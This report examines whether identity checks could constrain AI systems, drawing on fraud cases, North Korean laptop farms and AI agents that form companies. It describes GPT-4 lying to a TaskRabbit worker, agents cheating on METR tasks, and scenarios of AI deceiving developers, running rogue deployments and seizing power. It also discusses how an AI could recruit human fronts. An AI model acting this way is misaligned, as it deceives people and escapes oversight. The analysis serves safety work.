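A fraudster using a synthetic identity can repay small debts for a long time before running up a large one and disappearing. To the lender, this looks like an ordinary customer who stopped paying. According to the Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud*, many of these losses appear in the statistics as credit losses rather than fraud.

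Estimates of the total therefore vary widely. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2019) gives a figure for 2016, and the Boston Fed, one of its regional banks, gives later ones in *A victimless crime?* (2022) and *Synthetic identity fraud*, a 2025 interview. *What is synthetic identity fraud*, by Mitek, a company that sells identity checks, quotes narrower estimates by the research firm Datos Insights.

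| Year of losses | Estimated US losses | What the estimate covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6 billion | Losses to lenders | Federal Reserve |
| 2020 | $1.8 billion | Unsecured credit only | Mitek |
| About 2020 | $8 billion | Synthetic identity fraud in general | Boston Fed, 2025 |
| 2020 | $20 billion | Synthetic identity fraud in general | Boston Fed, 2022 |
| 2025 | $2.9 billion | Unsecured credit only | Mitek |
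| About 2025 | Over $30 billion | Synthetic identity fraud in general | Boston Fed, 2025 |

The highest estimate for 2020 is 11 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from differences in scope. For example, estimates that cover only unsecured credit leave out false benefit claims. But the Boston Fed's two figures for about the same year also differ by a factor of 2.5. Lenders do not agree on what counts as a synthetic identity or how to find one, so every total depends on guesses about the cases they miss. Losses are probably in the billions of dollars a year and rising, although better detection would also raise the figures.

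None of these estimates measures how often an invented applicant passes a check. The interview suggests why criminals want the accounts. Mike Timoney, a payments fraud specialist at the Boston Fed, explains that fraudsters used to depend on money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. Mules take effort to recruit and expect a share of the money, and criminals avoid both problems by using an account in a synthetic name.

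Synthetic identities and recruited humans are therefore substitutes. If banks get better at spotting invented people, criminals can go back to paying real people, and an AI would have the same choice. Timoney adds that some banks stopped taking online applications after a surge of false ones, and that many smaller banks still require customers to come to a branch.

### Official warnings about deepfakes

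In November 2024, FinCEN (2024) warned of deepfakes aimed at banks. Reports of suspected deepfakes had increased over the previous two years, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). Banks often found AI-made identity documents only when they rechecked the papers a customer had used to open an account, which implies that the papers had passed the first check.

The Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) states that criminals have opened accounts with identities probably made by generative AI, and have used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. The Treasury takes this evidence from the 2024 alert, so it dates from 2024 or earlier. The assessment also reports that the FBI's complaint centre received more than 9,000 complaints involving AI in the first seven months of 2025. Those complaints cover every kind of scam, including cloned voices and fake romances,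 so they are weak evidence about account opening.

The Federal Reserve warns in *What Is Real?* that deepfakes can pass the face and liveness checks banks use for new accounts. It cites an industry report that synthetic identity fraud rose eightfold worldwide in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the much slower growth in the US estimates. In December 2025 the Financial Action Task Force published a report on AI and deepfakes. According to Patomak's *Combatting AI-Enabled Fraud*, the report's remedies include confirming a customer's identity from independent sources.

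These warnings show that AI-made applicants sometimes get accounts, but they do not give a false acceptance rate, because a bank can count only the fakes it eventually finds.

### Ghost students and straw students

The US federal government awards more than $120 billion in student aid a year, and colleges pay students whatever is left after fees. In a July 2026 alert, FinCEN (2026) describes two kinds of fraudulent applicant: "ghost students", who enrol under stolen or synthetic identities, and "straw students", real people who lend their names for payment.

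A student must stay enrolled for 60% of the term to keep the full student aid payment, so a fraudster who passes the identity check at enrolment must still hand in coursework for weeks. FinCEN warns that fraudsters may use chatbots for this, and the FBI knows of groups that pay people to do it. The Department of Education says it prevented $1 billion of student aid fraud in 2025, but that figure excludes undetected fraud.

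Two convictions show how large a fraud one organiser could run before chatbots were useful for it. A woman in North Carolina enrolled about 80 straw students at community colleges between 2016 and 2023, did their coursework, and wrote to the colleges in their names. The government paid out more than $3.5 million, and a judge sentenced her to five years in prison. In the other case, a university financial adviser and accomplices recruited more than 60 straw students over about 15 years. Many of these students received degrees, and the adviser was sentenced to four years in prison.

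The workload would normally limit how many students one person could impersonate. An AI that can write essays and emails removes most of that limit, but impersonating 80 students still requires 80 names.

### North Korean remote workers

The closest parallel to an AI seeking work is a North Korean government scheme that sends out thousands of programmers, many based in China and Russia, to earn money under other people's names. Sanctions bar American companies from hiring them. US agencies estimate that the scheme brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) puts the state's share at 85% to 90%.

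The worker is abroad, but the employer expects someone in the United States. So an American facilitator receives the company's laptop and keeps it at home, where the worker can operate it remotely. Police call a home with several of these laptops a laptop farm.

The table covers five sets of convictions. Its figures come from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) and three Justice Department statements from 2026: *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* on the Wangs, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* on Prince and Knoot, and *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* on the men prosecuted in Georgia.

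| Facilitators | Firms deceived | Money earned | Paid to facilitators | Period | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 311 | Over $17 million | Not stated | Several years, to October 2023 | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | Over 100 | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000 | 2021 to October 2024 | 108 and 92 months for the Wangs |
| Erick Prince | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | $89,000 | June 2020 to August 2024 | 18 months |
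| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | July 2022 to August 2023 | 18 months |
| Three men in the Georgia case | Not stated | About $1.28 million | About $59,000 | September 2019 to November 2022 | 12 months for one of them |

The victims included large companies with professional hiring departments. Nike identified itself as one of Chapman's victims and had paid the worker it hired $70,000, according to Fortune (2025). Chapman's clients also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies but mostly failed. This is one of the few recorded failures, and the IRS does not explain what stopped them.

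The schemes lasted for years, but most of the individual jobs probably did not. Chapman's clients earned an average of about $55,000 per company, and the Wangs' clients about $50,000. If we assume a typical salary of $100,000 a year, the average job lasted around six months. A short job does not mean that the employer discovered the deception, since some workers may have quit or done poor work.

### How the schemes ended

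Three of the five schemes ended at about the time federal agents searched a facilitator's home. Agents found more than 90 laptops at Chapman's house, with notes recording the company and stolen identity linked to each. In the Wang case, they searched eight places in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. The official statements do not explain what first led investigators to these homes, so it is unclear how much the employers' checks helped.

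Police have since raided on a larger scale. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced action in 16 states and the seizure of 29 financial accounts and about 200 computers. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September 2026 agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 devices, fewer than five per home. The FBI has noticed operators spreading their laptops over more homes so that one search does less damage.

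Prosecutors announced charges against two other Americans at the same time, without saying whether they were connected to the Texas searches. The two allegedly helped North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026. If a court confirms those dates, the arrangement lasted longer than any scheme in the table.

The operators themselves seldom face trial. Eight people indicted with the Wangs were still at large when the Wangs were sentenced, and iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the latest disruption to be short-lived.

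### What the facilitators did, knew and earned

Most of the schemes relied on stolen identities. Chapman's clients used 68, and the Wangs' clients used more than 80. Some identities came from brokers such as Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold identities that foreign workers used to get jobs at 40 American companies. Didenko received a five-year sentence, according to CyberScoop's *Ukrainian sentenced to 5 years in prison*.

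The three men in the Georgia case lent their own names instead. They helped foreign workers get through video interviews, fingerprinting and drug tests, and two of them went to the drug tests themselves. The identity documents and fingerprints were genuine, and the men who appeared were who they said they were. Checking an identity document or a face could not have revealed that the résumés misstated the men's experience or that the employers were wrong about who would do the work.

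The pay was often tiny. One of the three received about $51,000, but the others got about $4,500 and $3,450. The court ordered them to forfeit much larger sums, totaling roughly the $1.28 million in salaries. If each order reflects the salaries earned under that man's name, the lowest-paid man kept about half a percent of his. The shares in the other cases were higher, at about 6% for Knoot, 9% for Prince and 14% for the group around the Wangs.

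These payments are real examples of the rent an operator pays for a person's identity. They suggest that strict limits on identities per person would not deter someone who earns a full salary from each identity.

Some facilitators knew very little about their clients. The Justice Department said in November 2025 that the three men knew the workers were outside the United States, but that doesn't mean they knew the workers were North Korean. Kejia Wang knowingly helped North Koreans. The FBI describes both witting and unwitting helpers, and reports that recruiters look for people in financial trouble who will do a task without asking questions. Such a person might work for an AI without knowing it.

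Criminal penalties may make recruits more expensive, but they deter only people who realise what they are joining. Knoot went to prison for 18 months in a case involving $15,100, and the Justice Department counted eight sentences for laptop farmers in five months.

### AI has joined the schemes without replacing the helpers

*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Nisos, a security company, infiltrated a North Korean group that used AI in job interviews and ran a laptop farm in the United States. AI could help the group with the interviews, but the group still needed an American address for the laptops.

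The North Korean teams now rely more on other people. The FBI says they are hiring facilitators for a wider range of tasks, partly because employers have become better at detecting the teams. They sometimes hand the whole job to freelancers in South Asia or West Africa for a fraction of the salary. The North Korean worker then mainly coordinates the people who do the work and appear for it. An AI agent could do much of that coordination by message.

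In the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), several governments advise online work platforms to strengthen their checks, for example by requiring in-person interviews. They also warn that North Koreans increasingly use stand-ins who can meet a client in person. An in-person interview would still make the deception harder, since the stand-in has to travel and be convincing. The interview would work better if the employer later compared the person interviewed with the person doing the job.

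The FBI recommends repeating identity checks throughout employment and combining many weak signals. It cautions that aggressive screening can reject honest applicants and harm victims of identity theft.

### Money mules and company fronts

Facilitators like these are rare compared with money mules. Police forces in Europe and elsewhere run a joint operation each year to find mules. The table draws on the European Banking Federation's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022), its *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* and its figures for 2021.

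| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

The totals depend on how many police forces take part and how hard they look, so the fall after 2021 doesn't show that there were fewer mules. For each recruiter, police identified between 23 and 57 mules. Recruiters may be harder to find than mules, but one recruiter can probably also manage dozens of people.

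Money mules usually keep part of what passes through their accounts. OCCRP's *Global Operation Targets Money Mules* (2023) describes the reward as "petty cash". Nobody has a reliable average for what mules keep, because the arrangements are informal and many mules are never identified.

It is also unclear how many mules understood what they were doing. The FBI divides mules into those who do not know they are helping a crime, those who ignore obvious warning signs and those who take part knowingly, but the European totals do not separate these groups. Arrest figures are a poor measure of how many took part knowingly, since police may lack evidence against a guilty mule and the figures may include recruiters. Some mules are victims themselves. The Treasury notes that romance scammers sometimes get the people they have deceived to launder money from other scams.

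Nominee directors are harder to count than mules because acting as one is legal in many countries. The North Korean cases include people who fronted companies on someone else's behalf. The Wangs set up three companies with no employees or business of their own, and the companies' accounts received millions of dollars from deceived employers. Prince used a company to supply supposedly certified workers. A bank that verified who was behind these firms would have found real Americans with genuine documents.

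### How far the comparison with AI holds

The facilitators supplied a legal name, a home address and a physical presence, which the operators lacked and an AI also lacks. The operators supplied programming, messages and money, all of which an AI agent with funds could supply. A facilitator does the same work to receive a laptop or take a drug test whether the client is a programmer in China or a piece of software, and AI agents have already hired people for small tasks. So the cases are good evidence that a remote operator can hold jobs and accounts for years through paid intermediaries.

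But the people who ran these schemes used some methods that depended on being human. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet the organisers, including a former classmate. An AI would have to win recruits' trust remotely or rely on recruits who need less of it.

An AI would also have to stop recruits from cheating. Some salaries went into accounts in the facilitators' own names, so a facilitator could have kept the money, and no court would enforce the bargain. Idena's operators had a similar problem when participants took back their accounts. The FBI reports that North Korean workers have threatened people with violence to get paid, and have hired Americans to intimidate them in person. An AI could send threats or pay someone to deliver them, but more people would then know about the scheme.

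The workers also had the support of a state, which could train them, organise them in teams and absorb losses. The FBI has found no other country that runs employment fraud on this scale. Smaller schemes do not seem to need state support, however. The North Carolina woman ran hers for about seven years without it, though she could recruit people as a neighbour or acquaintance, which software cannot do.

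Human intermediaries were also where police could intervene. Each facilitator had something to lose and a home that police could search, and one search could end dozens of jobs. An AI that used the same kind of help would have the same weakness. It would lose laptops, accounts and income when its facilitators were arrested, but the arrests would not necessarily lead police to whoever was running it, just as most of the North Korean operators remain free.

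An AI might avoid some of this exposure by taking freelance contracts instead of salaried jobs. A salaried job at a large American company requires a tax record, a local address and often company equipment. A freelance contract may require only an account on a work platform, which would leave no room full of laptops for police to find. North Koreans register such accounts with documents supplied by people in other countries, according to the governments' July 2026 alert.

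Court records leave out most failed attempts, so they cannot show how often such attempts succeed. Chapman's clients got jobs at 309 American companies. If they sent 3,000 applications, about one in ten succeeded, but if they sent 300,000, only about one in a thousand did. The larger number of applications is conceivable, since the FBI says that workers pay freelancers to apply for as many posts as possible. Court records also leave out undetected schemes. The North Korean schemes that ended in convictions and have known dates ran for about one to four years, and undetected ones may have lasted longer.

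## What AI agents have done when they met identity checks

The North Korean programmers had to pay Americans for a name, an address and a physical presence. The people who deploy AI agents have mostly provided these for free. Few cases have been documented so far, and many of the reports come from companies that sell services for agents. In each case it helps to ask who supplied the identity, what the AI did itself, and who would be liable if something went wrong.

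### A hired worker and a ticked box

In early 2023 a research non-profit tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 for OpenAI, partly to see whether it could acquire resources on its own. In one test the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. According to the exchange Boing Boing (2023) quoted, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

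The evaluators' own record, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how much they helped the model, although many people took the episode as proof that an AI had hired and deceived a person unaided. The model next tried to log in to a CAPTCHA-solving service and met a second CAPTCHA. It wrote that it could delegate the task to another instance of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher replaced that line with one saying that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, then let the model continue. In *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, thinkingaides points out that ARC also supplied the means to pay the worker.

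The model made up the lie itself, but ARC provided the money and at least one of the decisive ideas. ARC would have had to answer any complaint from the worker.

In July 2025 a user of ChatGPT's new agent posted screenshots of it clicking a box marked "Verify you are human" while converting a video. The agent wrote in its running commentary that the click was necessary to prove it was not a bot. The box belonged to a Cloudflare check that assesses the browser and its behaviour, so the click itself was almost no evidence of a human. The user had asked for the video and was the website's real customer, but the website had no way to confirm this. OpenAI was more cautious in January 2025, when it designed an earlier agent, Operator, to hand control back to the user at CAPTCHAs and logins.

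### Whose identity Manfred used

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, an American project that builds financial software for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company. JBizNews reports that ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio and said that Manfred had acted without direct instruction. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the agent had also obtained an employer identification number (EIN), which a business uses to pay US taxes, and held a federally insured bank account. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* presents the company formation as the developer's claim, which is sensible because nearly everything known about Manfred comes from ClawBank and its developer, Justice Conder.

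The tax number is the easiest part to compare with the rules. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* states that the responsible party on an application, who owns or controls the business and manages its money, "must be a person, not an entity", with an exception for government bodies. A nominee, who has only limited authority to act while the business is being set up, cannot apply. The online form also requires the responsible party's Social Security number or individual taxpayer number, and a third party who fills it in needs the taxpayer's signed authorisation, according to an IRS description of the system.

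Software cannot have either number, so the form must have contained a human's. The published accounts do not say whose, but Conder is the obvious candidate. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that Conder built ClawBank through a company in Kent, Ohio, the state where Aineko is registered, but this evidence is only circumstantial.

Either answer is awkward for ClawBank. If a human controls Aineko, the application may have followed the rules, but Manfred only did the paperwork. If Manfred controls it, as Conder's phrase "zero-human company" suggests, the human on the form was close to the kind of nominee that the IRS excludes. The number does not show who controls Aineko, because the IRS issues it online within seconds without asking the responsible party to appear or show their face.

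The bank account raises the same problem, because US banks must verify a human behind a new corporate customer. The order of events is also unclear. BlockEden.xyz describes an account in the new company's name, but JBizNews notes that Manfred's manifesto had already claimed a bank account in April, before the company was registered. If both reports are right, there were two accounts, and the first belonged to someone else, because a company cannot hold an account before it exists.

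The Treasury had already exempted American companies from the federal register of company owners, so no federal register would show who owns Aineko. BlockEden.xyz is therefore wrong to count the register as a further obstacle.

If Aineko ran up debts, creditors could normally claim only against the company's own assets. Anyone looking for a responsible human would have to start with the name on the IRS form and the bank's records. The new development seems to be that one agent completed the whole series of filings. Griffin makes the same distinction, noting that US law still ties ownership and liability to people or registered entities.

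Clawprint, a similar service, describes the arrangement more plainly. In its legal model, the agent operates a Wyoming company, while a human "sponsor" legally owns the company and passes the KYC check. The marketplace that lists Clawprint has flagged it for suspicious patterns, so its description is weak evidence that the service works this way.

### Companies and accounts opened through agents

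Meow, a San Francisco startup, offers business accounts through partner banks and lets customers' AI agents operate them. It launched the service in April 2026 and added company formation in May. The Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* (2026) reported that an agent could open an account and complete the know-your-customer (KYC) checks from one prompt.

Meow's own guide contradicts this. In *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, Meow's chief executive, Arvanaghi (2026), calls the identity check "the one step that requires a human". The agent signs up with a business email address, retrieves the confirmation code, and submits the company's details and its owners' names. It then sends the beneficial owner a link from Plaid, an identity-checking firm. The owner spends about five minutes photographing an identity document, taking a selfie and entering a Social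 Security number.

The agent never sees this data. Crawford (2026) explains in *Founder Identity Verification* that the agent receives only a reference number, a time and a pass or fail result. This keeps sensitive data out of the AI model's records and means the bank's evidence about the human does not depend on anything the agent says.

Crawford also describes what happens when the check fails. Owners can retake a blurred photograph, but each retry counts towards the bank's limit. If the selfie repeatedly fails to match the document, Plaid's staff review the case. An invalid Social Security number goes to the bank's compliance team, and a match with a sanctions list blocks the application immediately. The agent cannot resolve any of these problems itself. Neither post reports how often they occur.

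The check becomes less informative as the owner forms more companies. Crawford states that Meow reuses an owner's first verification for later companies, without asking for the document or selfie again. Meow also suggests giving each agent its own LLC, bank account and card (Arvanaghi, 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*). Five minutes of one person's time could therefore cover the identity checks for a dozen companies. That person would still be on record as the owner of each, but the bank would learn nothing new about whether they know what the later ones are doing.

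ANNA, a provider of business accounts, has tested having an agent register a company in the United Kingdom. UK law now requires a human director with a verified identity, so it is clearer who is responsible for such a company than under the rules that applied to Manfred. An agent can prepare and submit the application, but the director still has the legal duties.

### Agents that hire people

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by having it run small businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. An AI agent named Luna manages the shop and hires the staff. It advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. Andon Labs took the lease and is the legal employer, so an employee would bring a wage claim against the company.

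The people Luna chose had to show identity documents, like any new hire in the United States, but no comparable rule requires the manager who interviews them to be human. An AI agent can therefore direct people's work without passing an identity check, provided that a real company signs the contracts.

Other agents look for people through task sites. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets people offer their time and AI agents post paid jobs, such as collecting a parcel or attending an event. Its sign-up figures count people who are willing to work, so they are weak evidence of how much work has been done. A listing is also weak evidence that an AI decided to hire anyone, because a person may have told the agent what to post.

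Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, signed up soon after the site launched and earned nothing. Several of the jobs Rogers found were publicity for AI startups, which suggests that people with something to promote were behind them. This was one person's experience in the first weeks, but it shows why sign-ups and listings are poor measures of completed work. The TaskRabbit case is better documented than most of these jobs because ARC published the messages.

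### Refusals

Companies announce their agents' successes, so refusals are harder to find. Sometimes the agent itself refuses, as Perplexity's Comet did when it declined to fill in login forms during the CAPTCHA tests. Whether an agent refuses depends on how a company has trained and configured it.

Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that JPMorgan and some other large US banks restrict AI agents' access to customers' personal accounts, while smaller banks are allowing it. An agent's access may therefore depend more on its user's bank than on what the agent can do.

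In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's Comet agent shopped in customers' accounts while passing as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same permissions as the user. The customers had consented, so nobody had stolen an identity. The companies disagree about whether a customer's consent is enough, or whether the shop must also know that software is acting and be able to refuse it.

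### How a person lends authority to an agent

Sharing a password is the simplest form of delegation, but the bank or shop then cannot distinguish the agent from its user. Newer schemes give the agent its own credentials. A typical design works as follows:

1. The agent's software creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. A person who has already passed an identity check signs a statement that names the agent's public key, what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when the permission expires.
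3. The agent sends this statement with each request and signs the request with its own private key.
4. The service checks both signatures and the limits, and confirms that the person has not withdrawn permission.

A thief who copies the statement cannot use it without the agent's private key. The person's own key never leaves their control, so they can cancel one agent without replacing their identity credential.

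Limits work best when the agent cannot change them. A user might write "never spend more than $100" in the agent's instructions, but text in a malicious invoice could cause the model to ignore that instruction. Meow builds the limit into the key the agent uses to access the account. Arvanaghi explains that an agent with a default key can read balances and prepare a payment, but a human has to approve it. Users can also let an agent pay without approval.

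Cancelling permission is easy when one company controls access. A Meow customer can disable an agent's key, and its access ends at once. It is harder when many services accept the same signed statement, because each must check a shared list of cancelled permissions or wait for the statement to expire. Suppose an agent can spend at most C dollars a day and its owner takes d days to notice a problem and cancel. The owner can lose up to C·d dollars. With k agents, each under its own limit, the maximum is

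k · C · d

A person whose five agents can each spend $200 a day could lose $7,000 in a week. A limit on the agents' combined spending would keep the loss from growing with the number of agents, but whoever enforces the limit has to know which agents belong to that person.

Stopping agents is difficult when they deal with many organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that one organisation controls, systems whose members agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation can stop its own agents directly, but in open environments it needs shared infrastructure to stop agents. The paper lists standards for agent identity among the parts of that infrastructure still missing.

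### What each scheme proves

Several companies now offer ways for agents to identify themselves. They prove quite different things:

| Scheme | What a valid proof shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| World's AgentKit | A person with a World ID has linked this agent to it | The person's name, and whether they are supervising |
| Signed web requests | The request came from a particular company's agent software | Which user the agent is working for |
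| Mastercard's Agent Pay | A cardholder has let this agent use a card within set limits | Whether the purchase is what the cardholder wanted |
| Google's AP2 | The user signed a particular purchase, or conditions for one | Whether the user understood the conditions |
| Coinbase's x402 | A cryptocurrency wallet paid for this request | Who controls the wallet |

AgentKit builds on World's iris enrolment. It lets a website see that ten agents belong to one anonymous person and give them one free trial between them. This stops an operator from gaining influence just by copying an agent, but because the person stays anonymous, the website doesn't know whom to sue.

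Signed requests identify the company that runs an AI agent, but not the agent's user. OpenAI's agent, for example, signs its web traffic, and a website can check the signature against OpenAI's public key to confirm that the visitor is OpenAI's agent. A shop could use this to admit agents from companies it trusts.

The payment schemes come closest to identifying a person, because a bank has already checked the cardholder's identity. The shop usually does not need the cardholder's name, since it can claim its money through the card network. AP2 also creates a signed record of what the user authorised, which should help if the user later denies approving a purchase.

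A payment through x402 is much weaker evidence. Because a wallet needs no identity check, the payment shows only that somebody had the money. That may be enough for a service that charges a fraction of a cent per request and delivers immediately.

### A registry of agents without people behind them

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains and recording how their clients rate them. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and is meant to let agents judge strangers without a central authority. Registering an agent does not require a verified human. Each entry is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else, along with the agent's identity and ratings.

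In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only roughly 12,000 had a valid description file that declared a service (3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of the agents.

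The ratings are even less reliable. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but it recognises owners only by their wallet address, and anyone can create another wallet. It also accepts numbers of almost any size and reports a simple average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating v changes the average to

(n·m + v) / (n + 1)

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

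Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil attacks by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first funds and flagging groups of wallets with a common source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | Median cost of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

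A reviewer can attach proof of having paid the agent. On Base, 713 of the 770 ratings that claimed such proof (92.6%) came from flagged reviewers, the same rate as for ratings with no evidence. The registry does not check whether the payment took place, so claiming to have paid did not make a rating more trustworthy.

Some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine, because separate people can have wallets with the same source of funds. For example, customers who don't know each other can withdraw money from the same exchange. Other patterns are harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then made no more transactions.

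Some flagged reviewers may really have paid, so the 92.6% figure also does not mean that 92.6% of the payments were invented. But only 6.2% of all reviewers on Base had sent any payment of the kind x402 normally uses, so most could not have bought a service from an agent that way.

Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction and limiting each principal's influence, however many wallets they use. They suggest grouping wallets by their funding or by an attested identity. Grouping by funding would work only until operators learned to fund their wallets separately. Grouping by attested identity would work for longer, but it would bring back the identity checks the registry was designed to avoid.

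### Which person answers

A CAPTCHA is meant to detect whether a machine is acting. When an agent works openly for someone, a bank or shop already knows it is dealing with a machine. The business still needs to know which person or company will pay if the agent makes a mistake, and whether they gave the agent permission to act.

Contract law generally attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses it, so a company is usually responsible for what its own AI does. Redwerk's *Responsibility Gap* (2026) cites a Canadian small-claims tribunal that held Air Canada liable after its chatbot invented a promise about a bereavement fare. The decision is consistent with the general rule but does not bind courts elsewhere.

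Disputes between users and their banks will be harder. The Miami Herald article quotes the software company SAS warning that banks face "a surge in disputes triggered by autonomous AI agents", such as one over an unapproved $900 toaster. US consumer rules generally treat a transfer as authorised if the customer gave someone else the card or login, until the customer tells the bank to stop. If this applied to AI, the user would bear the loss until they cancelled the agent's access. But regulators wrote the rules for people who borrow a card, and the rules do not cover business accounts such as Meow's.

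Knowing who is responsible also does not guarantee that they can pay. Arvanaghi recommends a separate LLC for each agent partly because "the blast radius stays small". This protects the owner, because an agent's mistake should cost no more than its company holds. But someone harmed by the agent may only have a claim against a company that holds very little. Delaware's proposed AI company would need a minimum amount of capital, but an ordinary LLC run by an agent does not.

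## Scenarios in which an AI needs to act as a person

The agents in these cases worked for people who gave them a name to use. An AI that pursued its own aims against its operator's wishes would start without that help, and no recorded case shows how identity checks would affect it. Several writers have instead described how such an AI might gain power.

A scenario is weak evidence of what will happen. Extra detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true, because every added step has to happen too. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. Scenarios are more useful for showing which assumptions matter, since a reader can change one and see whether the ending still follows.

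The most detailed example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), which follows a fictional American AI company, OpenBrain. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but still describe their task as impossible. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

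Another writer's variation, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, assumes that AIs outside human control begin copying themselves across the internet in mid-2026. The constant crises push governments to cooperate, and the United States no longer dominates the outcome. The politics of the story therefore depend heavily on whether AIs can survive outside their developers' computers, where they would face identity checks.

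### An argument with four premises

The case for relying on identity checks goes roughly like this:

1. An AI seeking power needs accounts, contracts or public offices.
2. It can get them only by passing as a person.
3. It cannot pass as a person at scale.
4. It has no substitute for doing so.

Power here means control over money, computers, people or institutions that others cannot easily take back. Good identity checks would stop the AI if all four premises are true, and might still slow it down if one is only partly true.

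### What an AI would need to own or rent

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on the blog Cold Takes, examines the first premise indirectly. It assumes that AIs with roughly human abilities coordinate to overthrow humanity. Humans could still shut down the servers, so the AIs would need somebody to own or rent at least one "headquarters", a property where they could run computers and build equipment safely.

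That supports the first premise, but the AI might need very few identities. Karnofsky assumes that training the first such AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers used for training could then run copies for a combined 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. The copies could all run on servers rented by one customer, without the 300 million names on leases and payrolls that a human workforce of that size would need.

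An AI might also steal computing power, which wouldn't require opening an account. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model called Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. But the owner of a hacked server may notice and switch it off, and factories and workforces are much harder to steal. The first premise is therefore weakest for computing power in the short run and stronger for anything physical that the AI has to keep.

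### An AI that already works for the institution

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* fits the second premise least well. By late 2027 a model called Agent-4 is secretly working against OpenBrain, but it does not try to escape. The company trusts it with research and cybersecurity, and Agent-4 expects to design its own successor. After researchers report signs that the model is deceiving them, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it.

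The successor, Agent-5, gains influence by being useful. It advises members of Congress and military leaders through video avatars, and everyone knows it is an AI. It lobbies and trades favours. Officials must still approve major decisions, but they almost always accept its recommendations. Later the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the government waives red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people take well-paid jobs where Agent-5 directs them through phones and smart glasses.

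In AI 2027, Agent-5 gets money, land and legal authority from institutions that already have them, so it never has to rent a server under a false name or claim to be anyone's employee. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The story depends much more on people continuing to trust the AI after the warning signs.

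An AI could also use its developer's computers without permission. The evaluator METR reported in May 2026 on whether AI systems could already start such "rogue deployments". 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that they might try because of training that rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Cheating on a test is much less serious than running hidden copies. Hidden copies would use servers that the company already pays for. Karnofsky describes a more extreme scenario, in which AIs fake evidence of useful work while using a company's server farm as their headquarters.

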